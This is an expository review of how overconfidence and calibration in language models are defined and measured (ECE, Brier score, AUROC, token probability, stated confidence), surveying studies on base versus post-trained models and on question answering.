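# Overconfidence in language models outside software, and how it compares with overconfidence in code

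## What overconfidence means and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each token according to a set of probabilities. A model is overconfident when its confidence in its answers is higher, on average, than the share of them that are right.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models predict their own success on programming tasks. The models were overconfident, though mostly better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they could not. Barkan et al. call this "consistent with prior studies on LLM overconfidence and calibration in other contexts" and cite seven papers, most of which propose a remedy. If those papers measured the same quantity in the same way, they are close to replications in new fields, and the overconfidence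 probably has little to do with programming. But the findings may agree mostly in their use of the word "overconfidence" if the papers measured different quantities.

### The measures

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by this condition:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

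If a model is well calibrated, 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. A well-calibrated model can still be of little help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a model that gives 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to check.

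Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. Write pᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over N answers:

overconfidence = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ − (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from psychology. Barkan and colleagues compute the same quantity by subtracting the true success rate from the predicted one, so a negative result means underconfidence.

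Many papers report expected calibration error (ECE) instead. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, drop the sign, and average the gaps, weighting each bin m by the number of answers nₘ in it:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

ECE ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can both have an ECE of 0.15. Michael and colleagues therefore compute overconfidence separately. Overconfidence can't exceed ECE, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the overall mean but add up in ECE. The two are equal when no bin is underconfident.

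The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that assigns 50% confidence to every answer scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. *EpiCaR* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Resolution is the extent to which accuracy differs between confidence levels, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy.

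Discrimination concerns the order of the confidences and ignores their size. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. With p⁺ for the confidence in a randomly drawn right answer and p⁻ for that in a randomly drawn wrong one:

AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ P(p⁺ = p⁻)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that inflating every confidence by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged. A model can therefore be badly overconfident and still discriminate well, so the two parts of Barkan and colleagues' finding need separate evidence.

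### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It assigns 90% confidence to 60 of its answers, and 42 of those are right. It assigns 60% confidence to the other 40, and 30 of those are right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | +20 points |
| 60% | 40 | 30 | 75% | −15 points |
| 78% (mean) | 100 | 72 | 72% | +6 points |

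Overconfidence is 6 points. ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.18. AUROC compares each of the 72 right answers with each of the 28 wrong ones, which makes 2,016 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 420 pairs (42 × 10), the wrong answer has it in 540 (30 × 18), and 1,056 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 948 / 2,016, or about 0.47. The Brier score is 0.234, which is worse than the 0.202 from giving every answer 72% confidence.

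The model is far overconfident on most answers and underconfident on the rest. These errors partly cancel, so the 6-point gap alone makes it look only slightly overconfident. The ECE shows that the errors are large but not which direction they go. Only the AUROC shows that the ranking is slightly backwards, so a user who kept only the 90% answers would end up with lower accuracy than one who kept them all.

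Other patterns of confidence produce the same 6-point gap. In each row below, the model gets 72 of 100 answers right and has a mean confidence of 78%.

| Pattern of confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 (as above) | +6 points | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.234 |
| 78% on every answer | +6 points | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.205 |
| 92% on each right answer, 42% on each wrong one | +6 points | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.054 |

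A user of the model that reports 92% and 42% confidence could discard every answer below 50% and keep only right answers. Yet this model has the same overconfidence and ECE scores as the model whose confidence is worse than useless for separating right answers from wrong ones.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With ten equal-width bins, the 90% and 60% answers in the worked example fall into separate bins. With two bins split at 50%, they all fall into the upper one, the gaps partly cancel, and ECE drops from 0.18 to 0.06. Guo and colleagues use equal-width bins, whereas Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, put an equal number of predictions in each bin. Michael and colleagues add an extra bin for answers at exactly 100%.

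Kadavath and colleagues draw their calibration charts from the probabilities of all the options in a multiple-choice question, including those the model did not choose. Such a chart can reveal miscalibration at particular confidence levels, but it cannot show overconfidence on average. With four options, the probabilities sum to 1 and one option is right, so the mean probability and the share of right options are both 25%, whatever probabilities the model assigns. When they calculate expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions, they count only the most likely option, as other researchers do.

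### Accuracy moves the gap

These scores depend on accuracy as well as confidence, which is a harder problem for comparisons between fields. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that gives every answer the same confidence q and has accuracy a. Its ECE is |a − q| and its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). If q is 0.9, the ECE is 0.10 and the Brier score 0.17 at 80% accuracy, but they rise to 0.30 and 0.33 at 60% accuracy. The model's overconfidence triples from 10 points to 30 although its confidence stays the same. Constant confidence would therefore be enough to produce the hard-easy effect known from psychology, which is more overconfidence on hard questions and less overconfidence, or even underconfidence, on easy ones.

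Yang and colleagues propose controls for differences in accuracy between models. One compares two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. This cannot work between trivia and programming, because they share no questions. Another reweights one model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the other's. In principle this could extend to different question sets, but it requires the confidence for every answer, not just averages.

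A stricter rule for marking answers also raises measured overconfidence, because it lowers accuracy without changing confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) accepts an answer by default if it contains the reference answer or the reference contains it, and also tries exact match. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, code counts as correct only if it passes every test case.

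### Where the confidence comes from

All these formulas take a confidence as given. Researchers obtain one in at least four ways.

One measure of a model's confidence is **token probability**. A model assigns a probability to each token of its answer, given everything before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. The product shrinks as answers get longer. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.9. Probability is also split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Kadavath and colleagues avoid this by labeling the answer options with letters and reading the probability of the letter. For open questions, they use P(True). They have the model propose an answer, ask it whether that answer is true or false, and take the probability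 of "True" as its confidence.

A token probability depends on the preceding text, so the same answer can have one probability after a bare question and another after a prompt that also asks for a confidence. Kim and Kang therefore want researchers to publish the full prompt and to report a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE. They add a rule that is easy to break: the confidence and the mark must refer to the same answer, which must be the model's own, not the reference answer.

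**Stated confidence** is a number the model gives in response to a prompt. Kim and Kang ask the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. Michael and colleagues ask for a probability for each option and rescale the numbers if they do not sum to 1. This method works on closed commercial models, many of which do not expose token probabilities. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) raises that limitation as an objection to P(True). The drawback of stated confidence, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, is that it does not separate whether the model has any internal signal of its uncertainty from whether it puts that signal into words accurately.

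**Agreement among repeated samples.** A researcher runs the same question many times with some randomness and measures confidence as the share of runs that give the same answer. If eight of ten runs agree, the confidence is 80%. The intuition, given in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), is that a confident model should produce stable answers. A model can repeat the same mistake ten times, so some researchers compare answers across different models.

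**Wording.** Readers also judge a model's confidence by phrases such as "probably" or "I am not certain", and by refusals to answer. Scoring these requires converting words into numbers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* criticizes earlier work for relying on a fixed list of 18 hedging terms. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) objects to single numbers because people interpret hedges differently. It favors a distribution of confidence for the whole statement, where several hedges may interact.

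Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call token probabilities, stated confidence and behavior such as hedging "not interchangeable", because a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on another. They also observe that users, and programs that act on a model's output, normally see only the text. Stated confidence and wording are therefore more direct evidence of whether people can trust what a deployed model writes.

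### Before or after the answer

Barkan and colleagues distinguish in-advance confidence, an estimate of success before the model attempts the task, from after-the-fact confidence, an estimate of whether an existing answer is correct. They note that the calibration literature deals mostly with after-the-fact confidence, while their own work starts from in-advance estimates. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, also elicit estimates during the task.

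Estimates made before and after an attempt have different targets. If a model solves a problem in 70% of attempts, the ideal estimate beforehand is 70%. Kadavath and colleagues use this share of correct samples as the true value for P(IK), short for "I know", a probability that they train a model to produce from the question alone. Once the model has given an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, and an ideal judge would put its probability of being correct near 100% or near 0%. Because even a perfect forecaster can have an AUROC below 1 before the attempt, a lower AUROC before the attempt than after it does not by itself indicate worse self-knowledge.

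Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. When asked to predict whether it will solve a short problem, such a model might solve it in its hidden working and only then "predict" success. To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues set the budget for hidden reasoning to zero on their single-step tasks, which meant testing those models in an unusual mode.

### Base and post-trained models

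A base model has learned only to predict text. Its training penalizes low probability on the token that comes next, and Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that this penalty is lowest, in expectation, only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. This gives some theoretical reason to hope that a base model's token probabilities are calibrated, at least on text like its training data. A post-trained model is a base model trained further to follow instructions, please human raters or earn rewards for correct results. Those goals do not in themselves require probabilities to match frequencies. Chat assistants are post-trained, and the percentage an assistant writes in a reply is a different kind of confidence from the probability a model assigns to an answer letter. A low ECE for a base model's answer letters is therefore weak evidence about the calibration of an assistant's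 written percentages.

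## Confidence read from token probabilities

Token probability is easiest to use on multiple-choice questions. The researcher ends the prompt just before the answer and reads the probability of each option's letter as the next token. Free text is harder, because answers vary in wording and length. Even on multiple-choice questions, Kadavath and colleagues found their models worse calibrated when they wrote out the chosen option in full than when they answered with a letter. Writing out the option is the default format in BIG Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) measures calibration only on multiple-choice questions and describes measuring it on long answers as an open research problem.

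*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups free-text answers that mean the same thing and counts each group as one option. On this measure, base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even small ones with a billion parameters or fewer. They could become poorly calibrated when they reasoned before answering.

### Early findings of poor calibration

The first results were discouraging. Guo and colleagues found that the calibration of neural networks had become worse even as their classification errors became rarer. They also found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, often worked better than more complicated ones. A network computes a raw score zᵢ for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T first:

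pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature (T) above 1 pulls the probabilities of the options closer together without changing their order, so the top choice and its accuracy stay the same.

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities of the language models T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question answering, and found that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no". They then tried to improve the calibration by training the models further, adjusting the probabilities afterwards, and changing the models' inputs or outputs.

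### Well-calibrated base models

Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that large base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. This was their main result, and it is much more favorable than the earlier one, though researchers often cite the paper in discussions of overconfidence.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports tests of four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The questions came from BIG Bench, MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects), and three other tests, including TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. When the answer options were lettered, the largest models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and improved further when the prompt included five solved examples.

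Accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) had no noticeable correlation across the BIG Bench tasks. If the models had been equally confident on every task, the two would usually have been correlated, so their confidence was presumably lower on the tasks they did badly on.

The good calibration depended on which options were listed. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model picked the new option too rarely, and 20 solved examples did not help. As they point out, ordinary multiple choice only requires a model to weigh the listed options against each other. It does not test whether the model can tell that none of them is right, which is closer to what a model must do when a user asks an open question.

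A true-or-false format gave better results. The model judged one proposed answer at a time, either the right one or a randomly chosen wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

### Judging its own answers

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether an answer it produced is true or false. Kadavath and colleagues tested it on code as well as on trivia, arithmetic, school math problems and Lambada, a test in which the model fills in a missing word. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than answers in general.

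Without examples from the same test, the probabilities were poorly calibrated. Most were close to 50%, and almost all the arithmetic answers received more than 50%. Twenty examples made P(True) reasonably well calibrated but improved AUROC much less. The models could already separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, and the examples mainly taught them what probabilities to assign.

Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mostly on tasks with short answers. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary of what it would judge valid, or that it may be overconfident about them.

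### Predicting success from the question alone

P(IK) measures confidence before the model answers, so it is closer than P(True) to what Barkan and colleagues asked of their models. But Kadavath and colleagues read it from a small output layer they added to the model, rather than asking the model for it. They trained this layer and the rest of the model together on the model's own record of right and wrong answers. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They also tried having the model write a percentage, but dropped this after early experiments showed no major gain.

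On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated. The table shows results on other tasks for two classifiers, both versions of the 52-billion-parameter model. The first was trained only on trivia, and the second on trivia, arithmetic, Lambada and Python functions. A question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
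|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| School math problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The classifier trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score on them was more than four times that of a classifier trained on arithmetic. On Lambada, its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always predicting 50%. The Brier scores for school math are misleadingly good because the model failed most of those problems, so a low P(IK) was nearly always accurate.

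These failures were mostly underconfidence. On Lambada, P(IK) was far too low on every kind of question. On school math, which neither classifier was trained on, the trivia classifier was mostly underconfident and the one trained on four tasks was overconfident. An estimate made in advance can therefore be inaccurate on new tasks without being too high, and whether it is too high or too low can depend on the training data.

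P(IK), the model's estimated probability that it can answer a question correctly, rose when the prompt included useful information. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% with a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt.

It is less clear how much of P(IK) is self-knowledge, because a classifier could do well by learning which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on questions that only A got right and 40.8% on questions that only B got right. Model B's averages were 47.7% on the questions only B got right and 40.9% on those only A got right. Each model had some information about itself, but the differences were only 5.5 and 6.8 points, so general difficulty could still explain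 much of P(IK).

### Before and after post-training

All those results concern base models. In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested models they had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on human preferences scores the answers. These models looked badly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different tests. This is a strong correction, which would reduce a 97% probability to 68% if three other options had 1% each. Since the same temperature worked on all three tests, RLHF seems to have exaggerated the probabilities in a similar way on each. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause calibration problems that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

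OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two calibration plots that later papers often cite, one for the base model and one for the post-trained model, both on the same subset of MMLU. OpenAI calls the base model "highly calibrated", meaning its confidence generally matches its chance of being right, and says post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

The plots are weaker evidence of overconfidence than their reputation suggests. Like Kadavath and colleagues' charts, they include the options the model did not choose, so they do not measure overconfidence on average. If the model's probabilities were too extreme, accuracy would be below confidence in the high-confidence bins and above it in the low-confidence bins. Measuring overconfidence in the sense used for code would require the average confidence and accuracy for the chosen option alone.

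*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* measures confidence as the probability a model assigns to the option it chose, using practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. On questions where GPT-4's confidence averaged 96%, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar confidence, GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time, a gap of about 41 points. These figures cover one confidence level, so they may be a poor guide to the average gap over all questions.

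Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tracked the calibration of open models during training, using three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and answering MMLU questions.

For base models, Zhu and colleagues used Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. On ordinary text, every size had an ECE below 0.1. Larger models were better calibrated, most clearly on the Wikipedia names. ECE also fell with size on MMLU, although accuracy stayed only slightly above chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more aware of their limits. But a model that is guessing is also well calibrated if it gives each of the four answer letters a probability of about 25%.

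The post-training experiments started from LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta. The first step was instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses. One set of examples, Alpaca, was generated by an OpenAI model, and the other, OpenAssistant, was written by volunteers. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, especially with Alpaca, and more passes through the data worsened it further. Accuracy stayed broadly stable, so most of the change in ECE must have come from changes in confidence.

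The damage was much smaller with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. With LoRA, extra passes often changed ECE by only about 0.001. On MMLU, the first pass with OpenAssistant, or with Alpaca and LoRA, improved calibration.

Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the Alpaca model and found no significant further harm. This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless, for two reasons. They used LoRA for that step too, and their own experiments had shown that LoRA limits the damage. In addition, GPT-4 ranked the answers for their reward model in place of human raters.

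Later papers mostly attribute poor calibration to preference training, the stage that Zhu and colleagues found was not responsible. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with instruction tuning, and one with instruction tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) also report significant overconfidence after DPO, and describe poor calibration after preference training as universal across the models and methods they examined.

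*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that supervised training on example answers produces well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO cause overconfidence. It reports that supervised training raised average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, but AUROC measures discrimination, so this gain does not by itself establish better calibration. *BaseCal* (2026), by contrast, attributes overconfidence to both instruction tuning and RLHF.

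The disagreement may come partly from how heavily each team trained its models. Zhu and colleagues saw the most damage when they updated the whole model repeatedly on narrow, machine-written data, and instruction tuning on other data could do much less damage. There is more agreement that a finished chat model is usually worse calibrated than its base model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found this with and without the chat template, the markup that separates a user's messages from the model's, so the template alone does not explain the difference.

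Reasoning models complicate these comparisons. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) extended OpenAI's analysis to base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five developers in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. For reasoning models, they measured the probability of the answer letter after the model had written out its reasoning. The reasoning may already have named the answer by then, so a high probability for the letter could mean only that the model is repeating itself.

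### The same answer under different prompts

Studies disagree about whether token probability or stated confidence is better calibrated. Kim and Kang showed that the result can depend on the prompt. They tested each of five open instruction-tuned models, with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of short questions. Each model gave an answer and a stated probability in one reply. They kept the answer, its stated probability and whether it was marked correct fixed, and computed the answer's token probability after different prompts.

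| Confidence measure (mean of 20 combinations) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

By AUROC, stated confidence does better than token probability after the bare question but worse after the original prompt. Changing the prompt shifted the AUROC difference between the two measures by 0.189 on average, more than the average size of that difference after the bare question (0.145). The ECE difference shifted by 0.287, slightly less than its average size after the bare question (0.304). Under each metric, there was a statistically clear switch in which measure was better in 8 of the 20 combinations.

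The two ECE averages for token probability are almost identical, but the errors are in opposite directions. After the bare question, the mean token probability was 0.149, and it was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, it was 0.732, and above accuracy in all 20. Two researchers using the same answers from the same model could therefore report underconfidence in one paper and overconfidence in the other.

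Most of the shift came from the instruction. Kim and Kang first moved the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply, which barely changed the comparison. They then replaced the bare question with a request for a short guess, and the average AUROC advantage of stated confidence disappeared, even though this prompt did not ask the model to state its confidence.

Token probability also depended on which prompt had produced the answer. Kim and Kang collected a second answer to each question with the short-guess prompt. When placed after the bare question, the two answers had nearly the same token probability, with an average difference of 0.008. When they were placed after the prompt that had produced the first answer, the first answer's probability was 0.187 higher. A cutoff chosen for a model's own answers may therefore be wrong for answers from other sources.

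The method of combining token probabilities had a smaller effect. Using the first token's probability instead of the geometric mean changed the ECE comparison by 0.05 to 0.06. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer changed it by 0.181 after the bare question, because token probability was usually too low there and the stricter requirement brought accuracy closer to it. After the original prompt, where both measures were too high, requiring an exact match changed the comparison by only 0.005.

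The prompt had less effect on multiple-choice questions, where the models saw the options and answered with a letter. It changed the ECE comparison by 0.057 or less for four of the five models, and it never changed which measure had the better AUROC. The prompt also had less effect on base models. The favorable results for base models on lettered questions are therefore less likely to be due to the prompt than a finding of overconfidence in a chat model's free-text answers is.

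## Confidence stated as a number in question answering

Most users of a chat assistant never see its token probabilities, but they can ask it how sure it is. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a confidence level after each answer to an arithmetic question. As far as they knew, no model had previously expressed calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in ordinary language.

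The training left GPT-3's answers alone and changed only its stated confidence. The target was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, so if it got 21% of some kind of subtraction right, every answer of that kind was labeled 21%. This is crude, because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications and so even "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label. The roughly 10,000 training examples covered only addition and subtraction, with a median accuracy of 21%. One test set had questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, and a median accuracy of 65%. The other had multiplication and division problems that were harder than the training questions. Calibration error in the table is ECE with an equal number of answers in each bin.

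| Confidence measure | Brier score, several right answers | Calibration error, several right answers | Brier score, multiply and divide | Calibration error, multiply and divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Token probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
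| The same confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best measure on the first test set, but on the second it had the largest calibration error and a Brier score no better than a constant prediction's. It was too low on the first set because those questions were easier than the training questions. Kadavath and colleagues had a similar result with P(IK), where whether the estimates were too high or too low depended partly on the training data. So Lin and colleagues showed that a written number can carry information about correctness, but they did not measure how confident a model is without training to give such numbers.

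### Asking without training

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five post-trained chat models on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA (trivia), 1,000 from SciQ (school science) and all 817 from TruthfulQA. The models were prompted to give a short guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct.

Tian and colleagues mainly claim that stated confidence is usually better calibrated than the models' "conditional probabilities". They estimated these probabilities by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share that matched the most common one, rather than by reading token probabilities from the model. In practice, then, they compared stated confidence with agreement among samples. Doubling the number of samples made no meaningful difference for GPT-3.5. The table gives ECE for both measures.

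| Model | TriviaQA: agreement / stated | SciQ: agreement / stated | TruthfulQA: agreement / stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

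Stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and all three exceptions involved Claude models. The absolute errors vary much more between question sets than between the two measures. GPT-4's stated confidence was nearly perfect on trivia and very poor on TruthfulQA. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 expressed their confidence in phrases, they were less confident on TruthfulQA than on the other two sets, but still far too confident given how much harder its questions were. Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average "(squared)" error, so their figures may not be directly comparable with ECE in other papers.

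Small changes to the prompt mattered as much as the choice of measure. Asking GPT-3.5 for four guesses with a probability for each, and keeping the most likely one, cut its ECE on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.065. The idea comes from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident after they consider alternatives. Asking for the answer first and the probability in a second message raised the ECE to 0.340. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer did not improve calibration.

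### High, round numbers

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used eight question sets covering common sense, arithmetic, symbolic reasoning, law and business ethics. In their basic prompt, they told the model to answer the question and state its confidence in that answer.

| Model | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
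| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

Most of the stated values were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Xiong and colleagues think this pattern may be an imitation of how people talk. With so few distinct values, many right and wrong answers have the same stated confidence, which pulls AUROC toward 0.5. In the extreme case, GPT-4 reasoned step by step through GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and gave every answer 100% confidence. It got 93.6% right, so its ECE was only 0.064, even though its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

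That example also shows that a prompt can improve calibration without changing confidence. GPT-3.5's ECE on GSM8K was 0.660 with the basic prompt and 0.101 with a step-by-step prompt. Xiong and colleagues observe that confidence stayed in the same high range while accuracy rose closer to it.

They tried three other prompts. One had the model judge its answer in a fresh conversation. Another asked for its confidence in each step of its reasoning, and these numbers were then multiplied. The third asked for several guesses, as Tian and colleagues had. None was best in every case, but judging the answer afresh helped GPT-4 most consistently, and asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5.

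Sampling improved discrimination more. When GPT-3.5 reasoned through each question five times and the researchers measured agreement among its answers, mean AUROC rose from 0.564 to 0.730. On GSM8K, nearly all of the benefit came from better ranking, with AUROC rising from 0.548 to 0.927. On professional law, AUROC reached only 0.656.

Stated confidence still clusters near the maximum in small models. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, gave 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with a minimal prompt. The model's stated confidence was at or near the maximum on 97.7% of the questions, but it answered 57.2% correctly. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a measure computed from the probabilities of the answer's first token. The token probabilities therefore contained some information about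 the model's errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

Cacioli then trained the model on confidence targets based on its own accuracy over ten attempts at each question. The first version made discrimination worse, because it left out questions the model usually got wrong and so contained almost no low targets. A second version, which Cacioli labels exploratory, included them and raised AUROC to 0.774. The model then stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% for almost every answer. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated 5% and 77.1% of those it rated 95%. Mean confidence and accuracy were both about 50%, so overconfidence was close to zero even though each group was off by 17 or 18 points. Accuracy also fell by 7.5 points.

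### Better and still too high

The findings of Tian and colleagues and those of Xiong and colleagues are mostly compatible, though they are sometimes presented as conflicting. Tian and colleagues claim that stated confidence is better calibrated than another measure, while Xiong and colleagues claim that it is too high. If a model is right half the time, a measure that averages 75% is much better than one that averages 95%, but it is still 25 points too high. In Tian and colleagues' table, GPT-4's calibration error on TruthfulQA is lower for stated confidence (0.350) than for the other measure (0.445), but it is still nearly twice GPT-4's average error in Xiong and colleagues' study.

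The two teams also asked different kinds of questions. Tian and colleagues tested recall of facts and left open whether their results would hold for reasoning. Xiong and colleagues tested mostly reasoning and found agreement among samples more useful. A plausible explanation is that a model that slips in a calculation tends to get a different answer on the next attempt, whereas a model that has learned a false fact can repeat it every time. Neither team tested this. The metrics also explain part of the difference, because sampling mainly improved AUROC for Xiong and colleagues. Their mean ECE was 0.187 with five samples and 0.178 with a single reply containing several guesses.

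### Underconfidence on an easy task

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) report mean confidence and accuracy separately in *Overconfidence is Key*, which makes their early figures the most useful for a comparison with code. In December 2023 they gave four models 100 items from each of three tasks: deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, solving GSM8K problems, and finding names in a text. Two of the models could not do the last task reliably. Their "net calibration error" is accuracy minus confidence, so the signs below are reversed to make positive values mean overconfidence.

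| Task | Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-4 | 92.0% | 78.5% | −13.5 points |
| Sentiment | GPT-3.5 | 77.0% | 76.9% | −0.1 points |
| Sentiment | Llama 2 70B | 91.0% | 80.6% | −10.4 points |
| Sentiment | PaLM 2 | 90.0% | 79.4% | −10.6 points |
| Math problems | GPT-4 | 93.0% | 99.8% | +6.8 points |
| Math problems | GPT-3.5 | 25.0% | 99.8% | +74.8 points |
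| Math problems | Llama 2 70B | 43.0% | 94.7% | +51.7 points |
| Math problems | PaLM 2 | 56.0% | 99.6% | +43.6 points |
| Names in text | GPT-4 | 95.3% | 97.9% | +2.6 points |
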